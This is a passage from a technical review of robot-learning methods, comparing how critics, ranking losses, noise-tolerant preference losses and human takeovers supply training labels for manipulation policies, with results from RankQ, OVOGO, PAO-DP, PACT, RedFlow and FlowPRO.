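On a real robot, RankQ and Cal-QL were nearly equal. The starting policy stacked the cubes in 43.1 percent of 72 trials, and the Cal-QL policy did so in 84.7 percent. A RankQ policy from partway through training reached 88.9 percent, three more successes than Cal-QL, and the fully trained one reached 84.7 percent. The fully trained policy had learned to save time by dropping the cube from a height, which worked in the simulator, but real cubes bounced. Both RankQ policies were faster than Cal-QL's.

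### OVOGO's limits on ranking

RankQ still bootstraps from actions drawn from the current policy. Yang and colleagues' OVOGO keeps such actions out of its targets. Its critic learns long-term values from recorded actions, rewards and next states, as implicit Q-learning does. Instead of using an expectile, it predicts the distribution of scores among recorded actions and takes a value between the 50th and 70th percentiles, lower where the distribution is wider. Invented actions appear only in ranking comparisons, mostly the same ones as in RankQ, so a misjudged score for a nudged squeeze never becomes a target for the moments before it.

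Ranking can still distort the scores, because RankQ's loss never quite stops pushing two actions apart. For a gap g = Q(better) − Q(worse), OVOGO uses

loss = max( 0, T · log(1 + e^(−g/T)) − T · log(1 + e^(−1/T)) )

where T is a temperature, set to 0.1. At a gap of 0.3, the push has a strength of 0.43 with T = 1 but only 0.05 with T = 0.1. At a gap of 1, the loss reaches zero and the push stops. Returns in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, so a larger gap could not be real.

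The policy then generates eight new action chunks for a recorded state, and the frozen critic scores them with ten output heads. Each head's average over the eight candidates is subtracted from its scores. A candidate counts as better only if all ten results are positive, and as worse only if all ten are negative. In either case, OVOGO uses the result closest to zero. It ignores candidates whose results have mixed signs. Subtracting the average removes any error that a head makes equally on all eight candidates, so the caution applies to the differences between actions, which matter for ranking. If the ten signs were random and independent, they would all match for a given candidate once in 512 times. However, the heads share an image encoder and learn from the same data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

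OVOGO's training raises the probability of better candidates and lowers that of worse ones, with a limit on each change. It uses judgments of how good or bad new actions are, whereas a DPO pair records only which action is better. Training also includes some imitation of successful recordings.

An ablation varied the critic's training but kept the data and policy update the same. RoboTwin is a set of simulated two-armed tasks. The figures are success rates in percent, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

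| Critic's training | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no critic | 60.7 | 71.4 |
| Returns only | 61.0 ± 1.4 | 72.4 ± 2.9 |
| Ranking only | 55.9 ± 1.5 | 53.3 ± 5.0 |
| Both, T = 1, no cutoff | 63.2 ± 0.8 | 71.1 ± 3.1 |
| Both, T = 0.1, no cutoff | 66.5 ± 0.6 | 77.0 ± 1.0 |
| Both, T = 0.1, cutoff at 1 | 68.2 ± 1.2 | 78.4 ± 2.0 |

The critic needed to learn from both returns and rankings. With returns alone, it gave the policy almost no useful guidance, which fits the weakness of learning from one action per state. Training it only on rankings did harm, probably because an invented order contains no information about which recorded behavior leads to success in the long run.

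Most of the benefit from limiting the ranking loss came from the lower temperature. The cutoff's contribution is less certain because, with T = 0.1, the push at a gap of 1 is already about 0.00005, so removing that push should change little. The gains of 1.7 and 1.4 points are also not large compared with the variation between runs.

Yang and colleagues also compared OVOGO with other ways of using the same experience. Best-of-8 selection and gradient guidance of sampled actions used OVOGO's critic without changing the policy, while LWD trains the policy along the gradient of a separate critic. DexJoCo is a set of simulated tasks for robot hands.

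| Method | RoboTwin | DexJoCo | LIBERO | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60.7% | 27.5% | 71.4% | 9/20 |
| RECAP | 64.2% | 29.0% | 76.1% | 13/20 |
| Best-of-8 | 64.2% | 29.7% | 74.0% | 11/20 |
| Gradient guidance | 63.3% | 29.5% | 72.3% | 10/20 |
| LWD | 67.1% | 32.4% | 75.2% | 13/20 |
| OVOGO | 68.2% | 36.9% | 78.4% | 16/20 |

OVOGO's clearest lead is on DexJoCo. On RoboTwin, its lead over LWD is about the size of the variation between runs. On LIBERO, imitating only the successful attempts reached 75.1 percent, so more than half of the improvement there did not require a critic. The simulation results for trained policies come from their best saved checkpoint, which favors them slightly over best-of-8 and gradient guidance.

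The real-robot test used a single task, stacking blocks with a five-fingered hand, and 20 trials per method. The 95 percent interval for the success rate is 26 to 66 percent for the starting policy, 58 to 92 percent for OVOGO and 43 to 82 percent for RECAP. OVOGO probably improved on the starting policy, but it had only three more successes than RECAP, which is too few to show that it is better.

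The critic also remained useful after the policy changed. When the final RoboTwin policy generated eight candidates and executed the one the critic scored highest, success rose from 68.2 to 70.4 percent. If the policy had thoroughly exploited the critic's errors, this selection would more likely have lowered the success rate.

### Does changing a successful action make it worse?

Both ranking methods assume that adding noise to actions makes them worse, on average. Yang and colleagues tested this on RoboTwin by adding noise to the action chunks that the starting policy generated. Noise of the smaller size used in training lowered the success rate from 60.7 to 56.1 percent, and twice as much noise lowered it to 49.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points.

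The averages support the assumed order, but they don't show how often it holds for an individual pair. With the smaller noise, the success rate fell by only about a thirteenth, so many of the altered actions probably worked just as well as the originals, yet the ranking loss treats all of them as worse. The test also altered the policy's ordinary actions, while training alters actions from successful recordings, which may be more or less sensitive to noise.

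The assumption is most likely to fail when the recorded action was mediocre but the attempt succeeded. A light squeeze gets the ball onto the plate four times in ten. For each of those successes, the ranking loss lowers the scores of slightly firmer squeezes as well as slightly lighter ones. The returns from firm squeezes can correct this if the data contains many of them, but with only a few, the critic learns a false peak at the light squeeze, and its labels favor the operator's habit over a small improvement. The same happens with a mistake that the robot later recovered from, because every action in a successful attempt counts as good.

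Distance can also be a bad guide to quality. If the arm can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a small change to the left-hand route may cause a collision, while a much larger change leads to the safe right-hand route. RankQ and OVOGO would both rank the collision above the safe route. Choi and Xu acknowledge that their assumption may fail when there are several separate good actions or when a small change has an abrupt effect. Such abrupt effects are common in contact with objects. For example, a gripper that closes a few millimeters too early misses the ball.

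## Preference losses that tolerate wrong labels

Even a well-trained critic mislabels some pairs. The methods below leave the critic unchanged and change how the policy learns from its labels, either by building the probability of an error into the loss or by limiting how far the labels can move the policy.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing assumes that every label has the same probability λ of being reversed, and trains on both directions in that proportion. Let m be the margin inside the DPO loss, which is η times the difference between the two actions' log-ratios. The smoothed loss is

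loss = −(1 − λ) · log σ(m) − λ · log σ(−m)

Its slope is σ(m) − (1 − λ). The slope reaches zero when σ(m) = 1 − λ, so training settles at

m = log( (1 − λ) / λ )

This margin is 2.2 for λ = 0.1 and 0.4 for λ = 0.4. When the labels are consistent, plain DPO keeps increasing the margin without limit.

A margin of 2.2 is much less strict than it looks, because m includes the factor η. With η = 0.1, a policy that began by choosing the two squeezes equally often would end up choosing the preferred one 3.5 billion times as often as the other. With λ = 0.4 the ratio is 58 to 1, or 98.3 percent. The best policy for the firm and light squeezes chose the firm one 97.3 percent of the time, and the λ that reproduces it exactly is 0.41. No two Q-values in the ball task differ by more than 1, so any λ below 0.27 sets a target that no real gap could justify. (For a diffusion policy these figures are only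 a guide, since its log-ratios are estimates.)

Zhang and colleagues use this loss in PAO-DP. On AntMaze-large-play, one of the datasets for the biggest maze, results improved steadily as λ rose from 0 to 0.4. On the Kitchen dataset with complete demonstrations, λ made almost no difference. Their explanation is that only the maze labels were noisy.

But the unsmoothed loss may have pushed too far, even where the labels were right. Smoothing also weakens the loss from the first update. At m = 0 it multiplies the slope by 1 − 2λ, so λ = 0.4 leaves a fifth of the original slope and gives the imitation loss relatively more influence. Running the maze task without smoothing, but with the preference loss at a fifth of its weight, would help separate the explanations. Zhang and colleagues varied that weight only on Kitchen. The Kitchen result slightly favors their explanation, because a loss that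 pushes too hard might have hurt performance there too.

The paper lists λ = 0.5 for one of the medium-sized mazes. At that value, both directions count equally and the label has no effect. The method's description requires λ to be below 0.5, so the entry may be a misprint. If it is correct, the preference labels contributed nothing to PAO-DP's score of 83.0 on that dataset, where weighted regression scored 82.3.

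### Correcting for random reversals

Smoothing keeps the policy from becoming too confident, but it doesn't recover what correct labels would have taught. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive a loss that does, provided that the reversals are random and their rate ε is known. With L(m) = −log σ(m) for the DPO loss, it is

loss = ( (1 − ε) · L(m) − ε · L(−m) ) / (1 − 2ε)

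Smoothing adds the loss for the reversed label, whereas this formula subtracts it and rescales the result. When the loss is averaged over random reversals, the terms for wrong labels cancel, leaving the ordinary DPO loss on correct labels.

Suppose people would choose the firm squeeze 75 percent of the time, but 10 percent of the recorded answers are reversed at random. The firm squeeze then wins 70 percent of the recorded comparisons. The correct margin is 1.10, and robust DPO reaches it. Plain DPO settles at 0.85, and smoothing with λ = 0.1 settles at 0.66. On this kind of data, smoothing leaves the policy further from the correct margin than plain DPO does.

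A critic's labels don't vary like this. If every label favors the same squeeze, robust DPO pushes harder than plain DPO. With ε = 0.1, its push stays above η/8 however large the margin becomes, while plain DPO's push approaches zero. The correction works only across many similar pairs whose errors are independent.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that randomly reversing a fraction ε of the labels multiplies their bound on the policy's error by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is a factor of 5 when 40 percent of labels are wrong. The proof covers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features. In experiments on movie-review sentiment and on conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, robust DPO tolerated noisy labels better than DPO or smoothing. They choose ε by cross-validation. Anyone using critic labels would need labels from another source for this step, because held-out labels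 from the same critic contain the same mistakes.

### Different treatment for different pairs

Smoothing and robust DPO apply one error rate to the whole dataset, although close pairs are more likely to be mislabeled. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a soft label q, the estimated probability that one item is better. Their method, DPO-PRO, trains against the least favorable probability p within

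(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q)

where ρ sets the degree of caution. If the policy already favors the first item, the method lowers q by √(ρ · q(1 − q)), and if the policy favors the second, it raises q by the same amount. With a yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, the allowed range shrinks to a point, and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO. A critic can supply soft labels, since the Bradley-Terry formula converts any two scores into a probability.

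For the two squeezes, q is 0.59. With ρ = 0.008, the smallest value in the experiments, the policy would squeeze firmly 86 percent of the time instead of 97 percent. With ρ = 0.1, the range includes 0.5, and the loss is lowest when the policy doesn't change. DPO-PRO then ignores every pair with a gap below 0.62, which could be most pairs in a task with returns between 0 and 1.

DPO-PRO's caution can lower performance when fewer labels are wrong. On a general set of language-model prompts with no added noise, DPO won 29.8 percent of comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers, and the most cautious version of DPO-PRO won 27.2 percent. DPO also beat every version of DPO-PRO when the noise reversed 30 percent of the preferences. At 60 percent noise, the most cautious version led by 24.1 percent to 21.8, but when most labels are wrong, a method can also gain simply by learning less from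 them. In a second task, where a language model writes reward functions for a public-health program, DPO-PRO won 63.9 percent of comparisons at 30 percent noise, against 45.0 for DPO. Without noise it won only 35.3 percent, against 55.0 for DPO. DPO-PRO did far better with corrupted labels than with clean ones in this task, which suggests that the evaluation itself is unreliable.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, subtract a target γ from the margin m, so the loss becomes −log σ(m − γ), and set γ separately for each pair. Pairs that the policy already separates widely get a larger γ and a stronger push than close pairs. They show that this is approximately label smoothing, with more smoothing for close pairs. A reward model chose the labels by picking the best and worst of five answers, which is fairly close to how PAO-DP picks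 its candidates. When they reversed 20 percent of the labels at random, their method averaged 24.7 on two benchmarks, slightly above a smoothed version of the same baseline (24.1) and the baseline itself (23.1).

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) goes further and uses the policy's margins to override labels. It gives each pair three weights, for a correct label, a reversed label and a tie, based on how the policy's current margin compares with those of recent pairs. A high margin counts as evidence that the label is correct, a strongly negative margin as evidence that it is reversed, and a margin close to the recent average as evidence of a tie. The loss then mixes ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a term that shrinks the margin. Training begins with ordinary DPO because the margins contain no information at the start.

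Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won 60.5 percent of comparisons with plain DPO, and the next-best method won 55.5 percent. Removing the option to reverse labels lowered PLC-DPO's average on four test sets from 59.0 to 51.6, while removing the tie option lowered it by only 1.4 points. The weights PLC-DPO gives to reversal are not error rates, since it assigned reversal 27 percent of the total weight when 5 percent of labels had been deliberately reversed. When Cho and colleagues reversed 20 percent of the labels, a reversed pair received a higher reversal weight than an untouched pair 73 percent of the time.

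The papers on robust DPO, DPO-PRO, adaptive margins and PLC-DPO tested only language models. Their labels came from people, language models or reward models, and their noise tests reversed preferences at random. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) tested diffusion policies on simulated robots. Its labels favored one way of doing a task, such as passing an obstacle on the left, and the researchers then inverted a random share of them. RoDiF treats each comparison as a vote and requires the policy to satisfy only a chosen fraction of them.

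On the obstacle task, the original policy passed on the left in 20 percent of attempts. After training, it did so in 88 percent with correct labels and in 84 percent when 30 percent of the labels were inverted. The best competing method reached 71 percent at that noise level. On block stacking the gain was smaller, from 26 percent to 52 percent with correct labels and 41 percent with noisy ones. On two of the five tasks, including the obstacle task, Vatsa and colleagues set the fraction to ignore using the noise level they had introduced themselves, which is not known when the labels come from a critic.

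### Errors that repeat

A critic makes systematic mistakes rather than reversing labels at random. If it misjudges light squeezes in dim scenes, it misjudges them in every dim scene, and no other labels for those scenes contradict the error.

Suppose 20 percent of the labels for the firm and light squeezes are wrong. In one case the errors are scattered at random. In the other, a fifth of the scenes are dim, and in all of those the critic overrates the light squeeze by 0.40, enough to reverse the label. The policy starts at 50 percent for each squeeze and can tell dim scenes from bright ones. With η = 0.1, training leads to these shares of firm squeezes:

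| Loss | Random errors, all scenes | Consistent errors, dim scenes |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Above 99.9% | Falls towards 0% |
| Smoothing, λ = 0.4 | 92% | 1.7% |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.2 | Rises towards 100% | Falls towards 0% |

Random errors do little harm under any of these losses, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones for every kind of input. When the errors are consistent, smoothing slightly lowers the policy's confidence in the wrong answer. Success in dim scenes drops from 60 percent to 41 percent with smoothing and 40 percent without it. Only λ = 0.5 removes the error, but it also removes the information in the critic's correct labels.

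The other methods have the same difficulty. DPO-PRO is less conservative when the gap is large, and an inflated score produces a large gap. PLC-DPO starts with a phase of plain DPO, in which it learns the critic's error, and the occasional correct label then looks reversed. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can be misleading when the policy and the reference share systematic errors. RoDiF's guarantee needs no model of how the errors arise, but it ensures only that the right policy is among those that satisfy enough votes. A policy that satisfies all the wrong votes and only some of the right ones can also qualify.

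PAO-DP's selection step also makes the errors one-sided. Suppose ten candidates are equally good, and the recorded action is equally likely to be better or worse than them by one standard deviation of the critic's noise. The top-scored candidate nearly always outscores the recorded action, and labels in its favor are wrong 41 percent of the time. The recorded action wins only if it outscores all ten candidates, so labels in its favor are wrong only 4 percent of the time. A single λ smooths the reliable labels too much and the unreliable ones too little. Two values of λ, one for each kind of winner, would fit better, but none of these papers tries this. Selection can also push the error rate above one half, which neither smoothing nor robust DPO can represent.

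*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) offers some evidence on biased labels from language models. It trains a policy to reproduce a reward model's scores, and a pessimistic version adds a further KL penalty. It did about as well as DPO when the preference data were unbiased and significantly better when they were biased. Caution about the scores seems to help with bias that a correction for randomly reversed labels would not fix, though a critic may be biased in a different way.

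### Limits on distance

If nobody knows which labels are wrong, training can still limit how far any one label moves the policy. PAO-DP does this with DPO's KL penalty, an imitation loss, and candidates that resemble the recorded actions.

The imitation loss can strongly limit how far a label moves the policy. With exact log-probabilities, η = 0.1 and equal weights on the two losses, they balance when the policy squeezes firmly 55 percent of the time. A wrong label moves the policy to 45 percent, which lowers its success rate from 60 to 58 percent. A diffusion policy could balance at a different point, because its losses only approximate these quantities. The imitation loss also allows larger relative changes for rare actions. In the same calculation, a label can raise an action from 1 percent to about 5.5 percent of the policy's choices.

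*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves that adding an imitation loss to DPO does not in general prevent over-optimization. Earlier guarantees for this combination assumed that the average of any two allowed policies is also allowed, which is not true of neural networks.

They also explain why a KL penalty can be too weak even when the labels behave as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If a policy always takes an action the operators took once in a hundred times, its KL divergence from the operators is log 100, or 4.6. For an action they took once in ten thousand times, the divergence is 9.2. The penalty only doubles, but there is a hundredth as much evidence about the action. Offline learning theorists measure this shortage by the average of π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) over the new policy's actions, which is 100 for the first action and 10,000 for the second.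 The chi-squared divergence grows linearly with that average.

Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, changes one line of DPO. It replaces each log-ratio log(π/π_b) with

π/π_b + log( π/π_b )

Suppose 1 percent of the recorded actions are a strange squeeze that always fails, and the critic scores it 1.0 and everything else 0.5. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy uses the strange squeeze 60 percent of the time under the KL penalty and 4 percent under the new penalty. The new penalty changes the choice between the two common squeezes much less, from 97 percent firm to 89 percent. It therefore mostly restrains actions with little evidence, where critics also tend to be least accurate.

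Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data their method needs depends on how well the recordings cover the policy it aims to match, whereas standard methods need recordings that cover every policy they might end up with. The theorem still assumes that labels vary as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. When one action wins every time, the new loss has no finite stopping point either. More labels from the same critic also don't reduce the critic's error. The experiments compare the method with DPO on text summarization, so its value for robots with critic labels is untested.

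### Dropping close pairs

A simpler precaution is to discard pairs whose scores are nearly equal. This works well when the actions were not selected by score, because labels then tend to be more reliable when the gap is larger, as they were for Gao and colleagues' household-task critic.

Requiring a minimum score gap is less reliable when the critic also selects the winner from several candidates. If ten candidates are all exactly as good as the recorded action, and the critic scores the recorded action correctly, any label favoring a candidate reflects only the critic's noise. A minimum gap of one standard deviation of that noise still keeps 82 percent of the pairs. Raising it to two standard deviations removes more near-ties and keeps 21 percent, but these are the pairs with the most inflated scores, in which the critic overrates the winner by about 2.4 standard deviations on average.

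A threshold helps if the candidates really differ by more than the critic's error, but one cannot tell from the gap in the critic's scores whether they do. Requiring several critics to agree on the order, as OVOGO does, removes some accidental winners but not errors the critics share. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that PAO-DP depends on accurate Q-values. For future work, they propose comparing whole trajectories by whether they succeeded or how long they took.

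## Checking labels against outcomes and human corrections

A low training loss can look like evidence that a critic's labels are right. For a bootstrapped critic, that loss measures the Bellman error, which is the difference between a score and its training target:

Bellman error = Q(s,a) − ( r + γ · Q(s′,a′) )

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's next action. If the expected error is zero for every possible state and action, the Q-values are exactly right. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto et al., 2022) shows that a small error, or zero error on a limited set of recordings, guarantees much less.

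### Consistent scores can be wrong

Both sides of the Bellman equation contain the critic's own scores, so their errors can cancel, and a less accurate critic can have a lower typical Bellman error. With γ = 0.99, a critic that scores everything 0.5 too high has a Bellman error of only 0.005 at every step except the last, where there is no next score to cancel the excess. A critic whose scores alternate between 0.05 too high and 0.05 too low is ten times as accurate, but its Bellman error is about 0.1, twenty times as large.

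Missing data causes a more serious problem. Suppose the new policy follows every squeeze with a smooth carrying movement that no operator recorded. The recordings don't determine the value of that movement. If the critic scores it 0.3 after a firm squeeze and 0.8 after a light one, bootstrapping gives the squeezes scores of 0.297 and 0.792. The Bellman error on both recorded steps is zero, but the label favors the light squeeze whether or not it is better. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that infinitely many wrong value functions can fit an incomplete dataset perfectly.

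They also compared two ways of training a critic on data from simulated robots. Bellman residual minimization reduces the Bellman error directly by adjusting both the score and its target. Fitted Q-evaluation, which is closer to ordinary bootstrapping, holds the target fixed during each update. Bellman residual minimization had a lower Bellman error, but its value estimates were further from the true values.

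### Comparing scores with outcomes

A better test compares the critic's scores with actual outcomes. For example, one can collect all the moments at which the critic predicted a return of about 0.7 and check whether the returns that followed average about 0.7. This works on a real robot because it requires only ordinary attempts by the policy that the critic is supposed to evaluate. It does require a fair number of attempts, since with 50 attempts and a true success rate of 70 percent, the measured rate is typically off by six or seven percentage points.

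But a critic that has learned only the state's value would also pass. It would give both squeezes the correct average score, 0.54, and couldn't rank them. The preference accuracy that Dong and colleagues measured compares actions in the same state, but it uses other critics as the standard, not outcomes.

Testing a label directly requires trying both actions from the same state and seeing how each attempt ends. A simulator makes this possible because it can save a state and return to it. *JKO-GRPO* (Kwon, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated attempts from a saved state to produce the training signal itself, without a critic. The robot policy first makes a complete attempt in simulation. The method then picks four random moments from that attempt, restores the simulator to each one, and runs eight continuations from there to the end. The continuations start with different action chunks,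 and each is scored 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training makes the successful chunks more likely. It also moves each chunk towards better ones in its group of eight if the gain outweighs a penalty based on the squared distance between them.

Each chunk gets only one continuation, so luck affects every comparison. If the firm squeeze succeeds 80 percent of the time and the light one 40 percent, then with one trial of each, the firm squeeze wins 48 percent of the time, the light one wins 8 percent, and they tie otherwise. With ten trials of each, the firm squeeze comes out ahead 96 percent of the time. For two squeezes that succeed 80 and 78 percent of the time, similar reliability takes more than 2,000 trials of each. Training can tolerate this noise because random errors average out over many groups. But when branching is used to check a critic, it can settle only large differences with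 a practical number of trials.

On simulated pick-and-place tasks, JKO-GRPO succeeded 90.3 percent of the time, compared with 84.7 percent for Flow-GRPO, a similar method that compares only complete attempts from a shared starting state. Branching accounts for only part of the gain. Halfway through training, moving chunks towards better ones had added 6.9 percentage points without branching, and branching added another 3.2. On two other benchmarks the total gain was one point or less, and every figure comes from a single training run.

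More trials would not remove all of the method's errors, because its results become outdated as the policy changes and depend on the simulator's physics. For example, the RankQ policy that learned to drop cubes from a height would have passed any branching test in the simulator where it learned this.

Best-of-N selection provides another check. The experimenter runs the robot with N = 1, 2, 4 and 8 and compares the critic's score for the chosen actions with the success rate. If the score rises while success falls, selection is favoring actions that the critic overrates, as in the collapse from 75 to 4 percent. This test is possible on a real robot because it doesn't require restoring an exact state. Ten attempts at each setting would reveal a collapse that large, but an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 75 to 65 percent takes about 330 attempts at each setting.

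A critic that passes a best-of-N test may still be unsafe to train on. Choosing the best of N candidates makes an action at most N times as likely as it was under the original policy, while training on labels can make a rare action hundreds of times as likely. A test with N = 8 therefore provides little evidence about a policy that training moves much further from the original.

A real robot can only approximate branching. In the closest procedure, from Wu and colleagues, the arm rewinds and an operator puts the objects back by hand. A person then makes the second attempt, so it may succeed because of the person's later actions rather than the first corrected one.

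### Human takeovers as evidence about the critic

Many robots practice with an operator ready to take over before a failure. Each takeover provides a comparison, with no extra labeling, between the operator's action and the one the policy would have taken in the same state. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, use these comparisons to correct a critic during training. Their method, PACT, builds on HIL-SERL, which trains a robot on its own practice and an operator's corrections. They argue that HIL-SERL gives too much credit to mistakes, because when an operator rescues an attempt and it succeeds, bootstrapping carries the reward back through the actions that made the rescue necessary.

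PACT first has to find those actions. A small network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how far the task has progressed. If its estimate drops noticeably within four steps, PACT marks the stretch from there until progress resumes or the operator takes over. It then compares two scores at the takeover:

gap = max( Q(policy's action) − Q(operator's action), 0 )

If the critic already scores the operator's action higher, the gap is zero and the training targets don't change. If it scores the policy's action higher, PACT subtracts the gap between the two scores from the critic's targets in the marked stretch, starting with 5 percent of the gap at the first action and rising to all of it at the last. For example, if the critic scores the policy's light squeeze 0.60 and the operator's firm one 0.50, the target falls by 0.005 for the first marked action, 0.022 for the one halfway through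 and 0.10 for the last.

The correction therefore applies to the actions before the takeover, not to the comparison that revealed the error. The robot never executed the policy's action at the takeover, so that action has no target to lower, and its score changes only if the network generalizes from the earlier actions. PACT also trains the policy directly, moving its action towards the operator's and away from the rejected one.

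Liu and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks with a real robot arm. The last two columns show the critic's score minus the observed return, averaged over the marked stretches.

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, PACT | Score minus return, HIL-SERL | Score minus return, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a toaster handle | 85% | 95% | +0.029 | −0.042 |
| Inserting a block | 73% | 90% | +0.114 | −0.061 |
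| Picking up a toy banana | 67% | 95% | +0.019 | −0.107 |
| Placing an eggplant on a plate | 55% | 70% | +0.054 | −0.146 |
| Moving a part between pegs | 10% | 62.5% | +0.060 | −0.152 |

Average success rose from 58.0 to 82.5 percent, the share of steps under human control fell from 47.1 to 32.3 percent, and average training time fell from 81 to 63 minutes. After 30 minutes of training on the insertion task, the full method reached 90 percent success, compared with 80 percent without the direct training of the policy and 60 percent without the critic correction, so the correction seems to matter.

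The table gives weaker evidence that PACT's critic is more accurate. On four of the five tasks, PACT's scores fall below the observed returns by more than HIL-SERL's scores exceed them. Liu and colleagues treat the observed return as a diagnostic, since nobody knows an action's true value on a real robot. They measured it on attempts that succeeded after a takeover. The policy alone would probably have failed some of these, so its true expected return was probably lower than the observed one. In that case, HIL-SERL overestimates by more than the table shows, and PACT may underestimate by less.

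A faster policy could have the opposite effect. With γ = 0.98, as in these experiments, a success 50 steps away is worth 0.36 and one 42 steps away is worth 0.43. If the policy had become eight steps faster since the recording, a perfectly accurate critic would score about 0.06 above the observed return, which is as large as most of HIL-SERL's figures. None of these averages shows whether the critic ranks two actions in the same state correctly.

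PACT's rule also assumes that the operator's action is better for the policy, which may not be true. Suppose the ball is slipping and the operator opens the gripper to start a new grasp. If the policy can't pick the ball up from there, opening it is a poor choice for the policy, even though it was right for the operator. A critic that scores this action lower is correct, but PACT would lower its targets anyway. RECAP relies on the operator even more, since it marks every correction as good regardless of the critic.

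Takeovers are also a selective sample. Operators step in when they see a mistake, so the comparisons include few near-ties and few errors that look harmless, such as a grasp that will slip later. Agreement on takeovers the critic has already trained on proves little, but a group could get a useful test by keeping some takeovers out of training and counting how often the critic scores the operator's action higher.

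OHP-RL, a method by Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, reverses the roles and uses the critic to weight the human corrections. At each takeover it moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one. A small network sets the strength of that push. It learns to output

σ( Q(operator's action) − Q(policy's current action) )

at takeovers and zero elsewhere. If the policy has since learned something better than the operator's action, the correction loses influence. But a critic that overrates the policy's mistake also weakens the correction, just where the policy needs it. Both effects are modest. As long as scores stay between 0 and 1, the weight at a takeover can vary only between 0.27 and 0.73.

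On a real arm, OHP-RL pressed a bell in 100 percent of trials, pushed a ball to its goal in 70 percent and moved a sandbag in 68 percent. HIL-SERL's rates were 98, 36 and 16 percent. SILRI, which imitates the operator more directly, reached 100, 46 and 66 percent, so OHP-RL clearly beat it only on the ball. OHP-RL's advantage on the sandbag appeared when operators steered the robot out of danger but not towards the goal. It then succeeded in 52 percent of trials, compared with 30 percent for SILRI. Rough corrections like these can be better than the action the policy was about to take, even if they are bad actions to copy.

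The critic's contribution is less clear. On the bell task, a version with a constant target weight of 0.5 at takeovers also succeeded every time, but took 3.0 seconds per attempt instead of 2.4. Mo and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on the harder tasks.

### Corrections that need no Q-function

Correctly labeling an action as bad doesn't show the policy what to do instead. *RedFlow* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds corrections from the robot's other attempts. It groups action chunks that started with the arm in a similar position and the task at a similar stage. Each chunk's score measures how much progress the robot made around that time, plus a bonus if the attempt succeeded or a deduction if it failed. For each chunk with a negative score, RedFlow makes a correction by averaging the positive chunks in the same group, with more weight on higher scores. Training pulls the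 policy most strongly towards good chunks, also pulls it towards the corrections, and pushes it away from bad chunks up to a limited distance.

RedFlow depends on a learned network to estimate progress, although it has no Q-function. Its grouping ignores where the objects are, so a correction may come from a scene in which the objects were in different places. Only 11.6 percent of the negative chunks in three groups of LIBERO tasks had a positive match and received a correction, but removing these corrections lowered average success on those tasks from 72.5 to 63.5 percent.

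Yan and colleagues compared RedFlow with several baselines that used the same 1,536 attempts per task group. The last row is the average over all four groups.

| Task group | Starting policy | DPO | CQL | Implicit Q-learning | Weighted regression | RedFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 63.6% | 66.8% | 70.4% | 71.6% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| Object | 61.6% | 64.8% | 63.0% | 63.4% | 66.8% | 70.4% |
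| Goal | 48.6% | 51.8% | 52.6% | 55.4% | 57.8% | 71.2% |
| Long | 50.8% | 51.2% | 52.0% | 52.8% | 53.4% | 55.2% |
| Average | 56.2% | 58.7% | 59.5% | 60.8% | 62.3% | 68.2% |

Most of RedFlow's lead comes from the Goal tasks. On the other three groups, its 95 percent interval overlaps that of weighted regression.

The comparison also disadvantages the two critic-based methods, CQL and implicit Q-learning. Their critics used RedFlow's chunk score as the reward at every step, so each chunk of a successful attempt earned the success bonus again, and a slow success could accumulate more reward than a quick one. A critic trained on a single reward at the end might have done better. On a real two-armed robot, RedFlow raised the success rate from 36 to 67 percent for folding clothes, from 63 to 73 percent for sweeping blocks, and from 71 to 84 percent for cleaning a table, with 100 trials each. Weighted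 regression reached 48, 66 and 78 percent on the same tasks. The robot trials did not include either critic-based method.

Yan and colleagues ran an ablation that would be a useful check for any labeling method. They shuffled the success and failure records among the attempts and trained again. Average success fell to 38.2 percent, well below the starting policy, even though more chunks received corrections than before. If shuffling had made no difference, the improvement could not have come from the outcome information in the labels.

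FlowPRO uses the pairs that operators create when they rewind the robot, instead of learned scores. After three rounds, it succeeded in 92 to 99 percent of attempts on four tasks with two starting policies. This was two to seven percentage points better than a baseline in the style of *π*0.6* that used the same corrections. The difference therefore reflects how each method used the corrections, and isn't evidence that human labels are better than a critic's.

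Another FlowPRO experiment shows why a policy's success rate can be a misleading test of the labels it was trained on. Wu and colleagues trained policies with several losses for one round on the human-made pairs for a packing task. Plain DPO succeeded in 13 percent of attempts, imitation of the good actions in 90 percent, and the full FlowPRO loss in 94 percent. When objects were in places that the original demonstrations never covered, the rates were 5, 75 and 91 percent. DPO had widened the gap between good and bad actions while making the policy worse at producing both. FlowPRO's loss prevents this by adding an imitation term and a penalty that keeps each action's training error near the reference model's. If the pairs had come from a critic, DPO's low success rate would have looked like evidence of bad labels.

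### Forecasting the effect of new data

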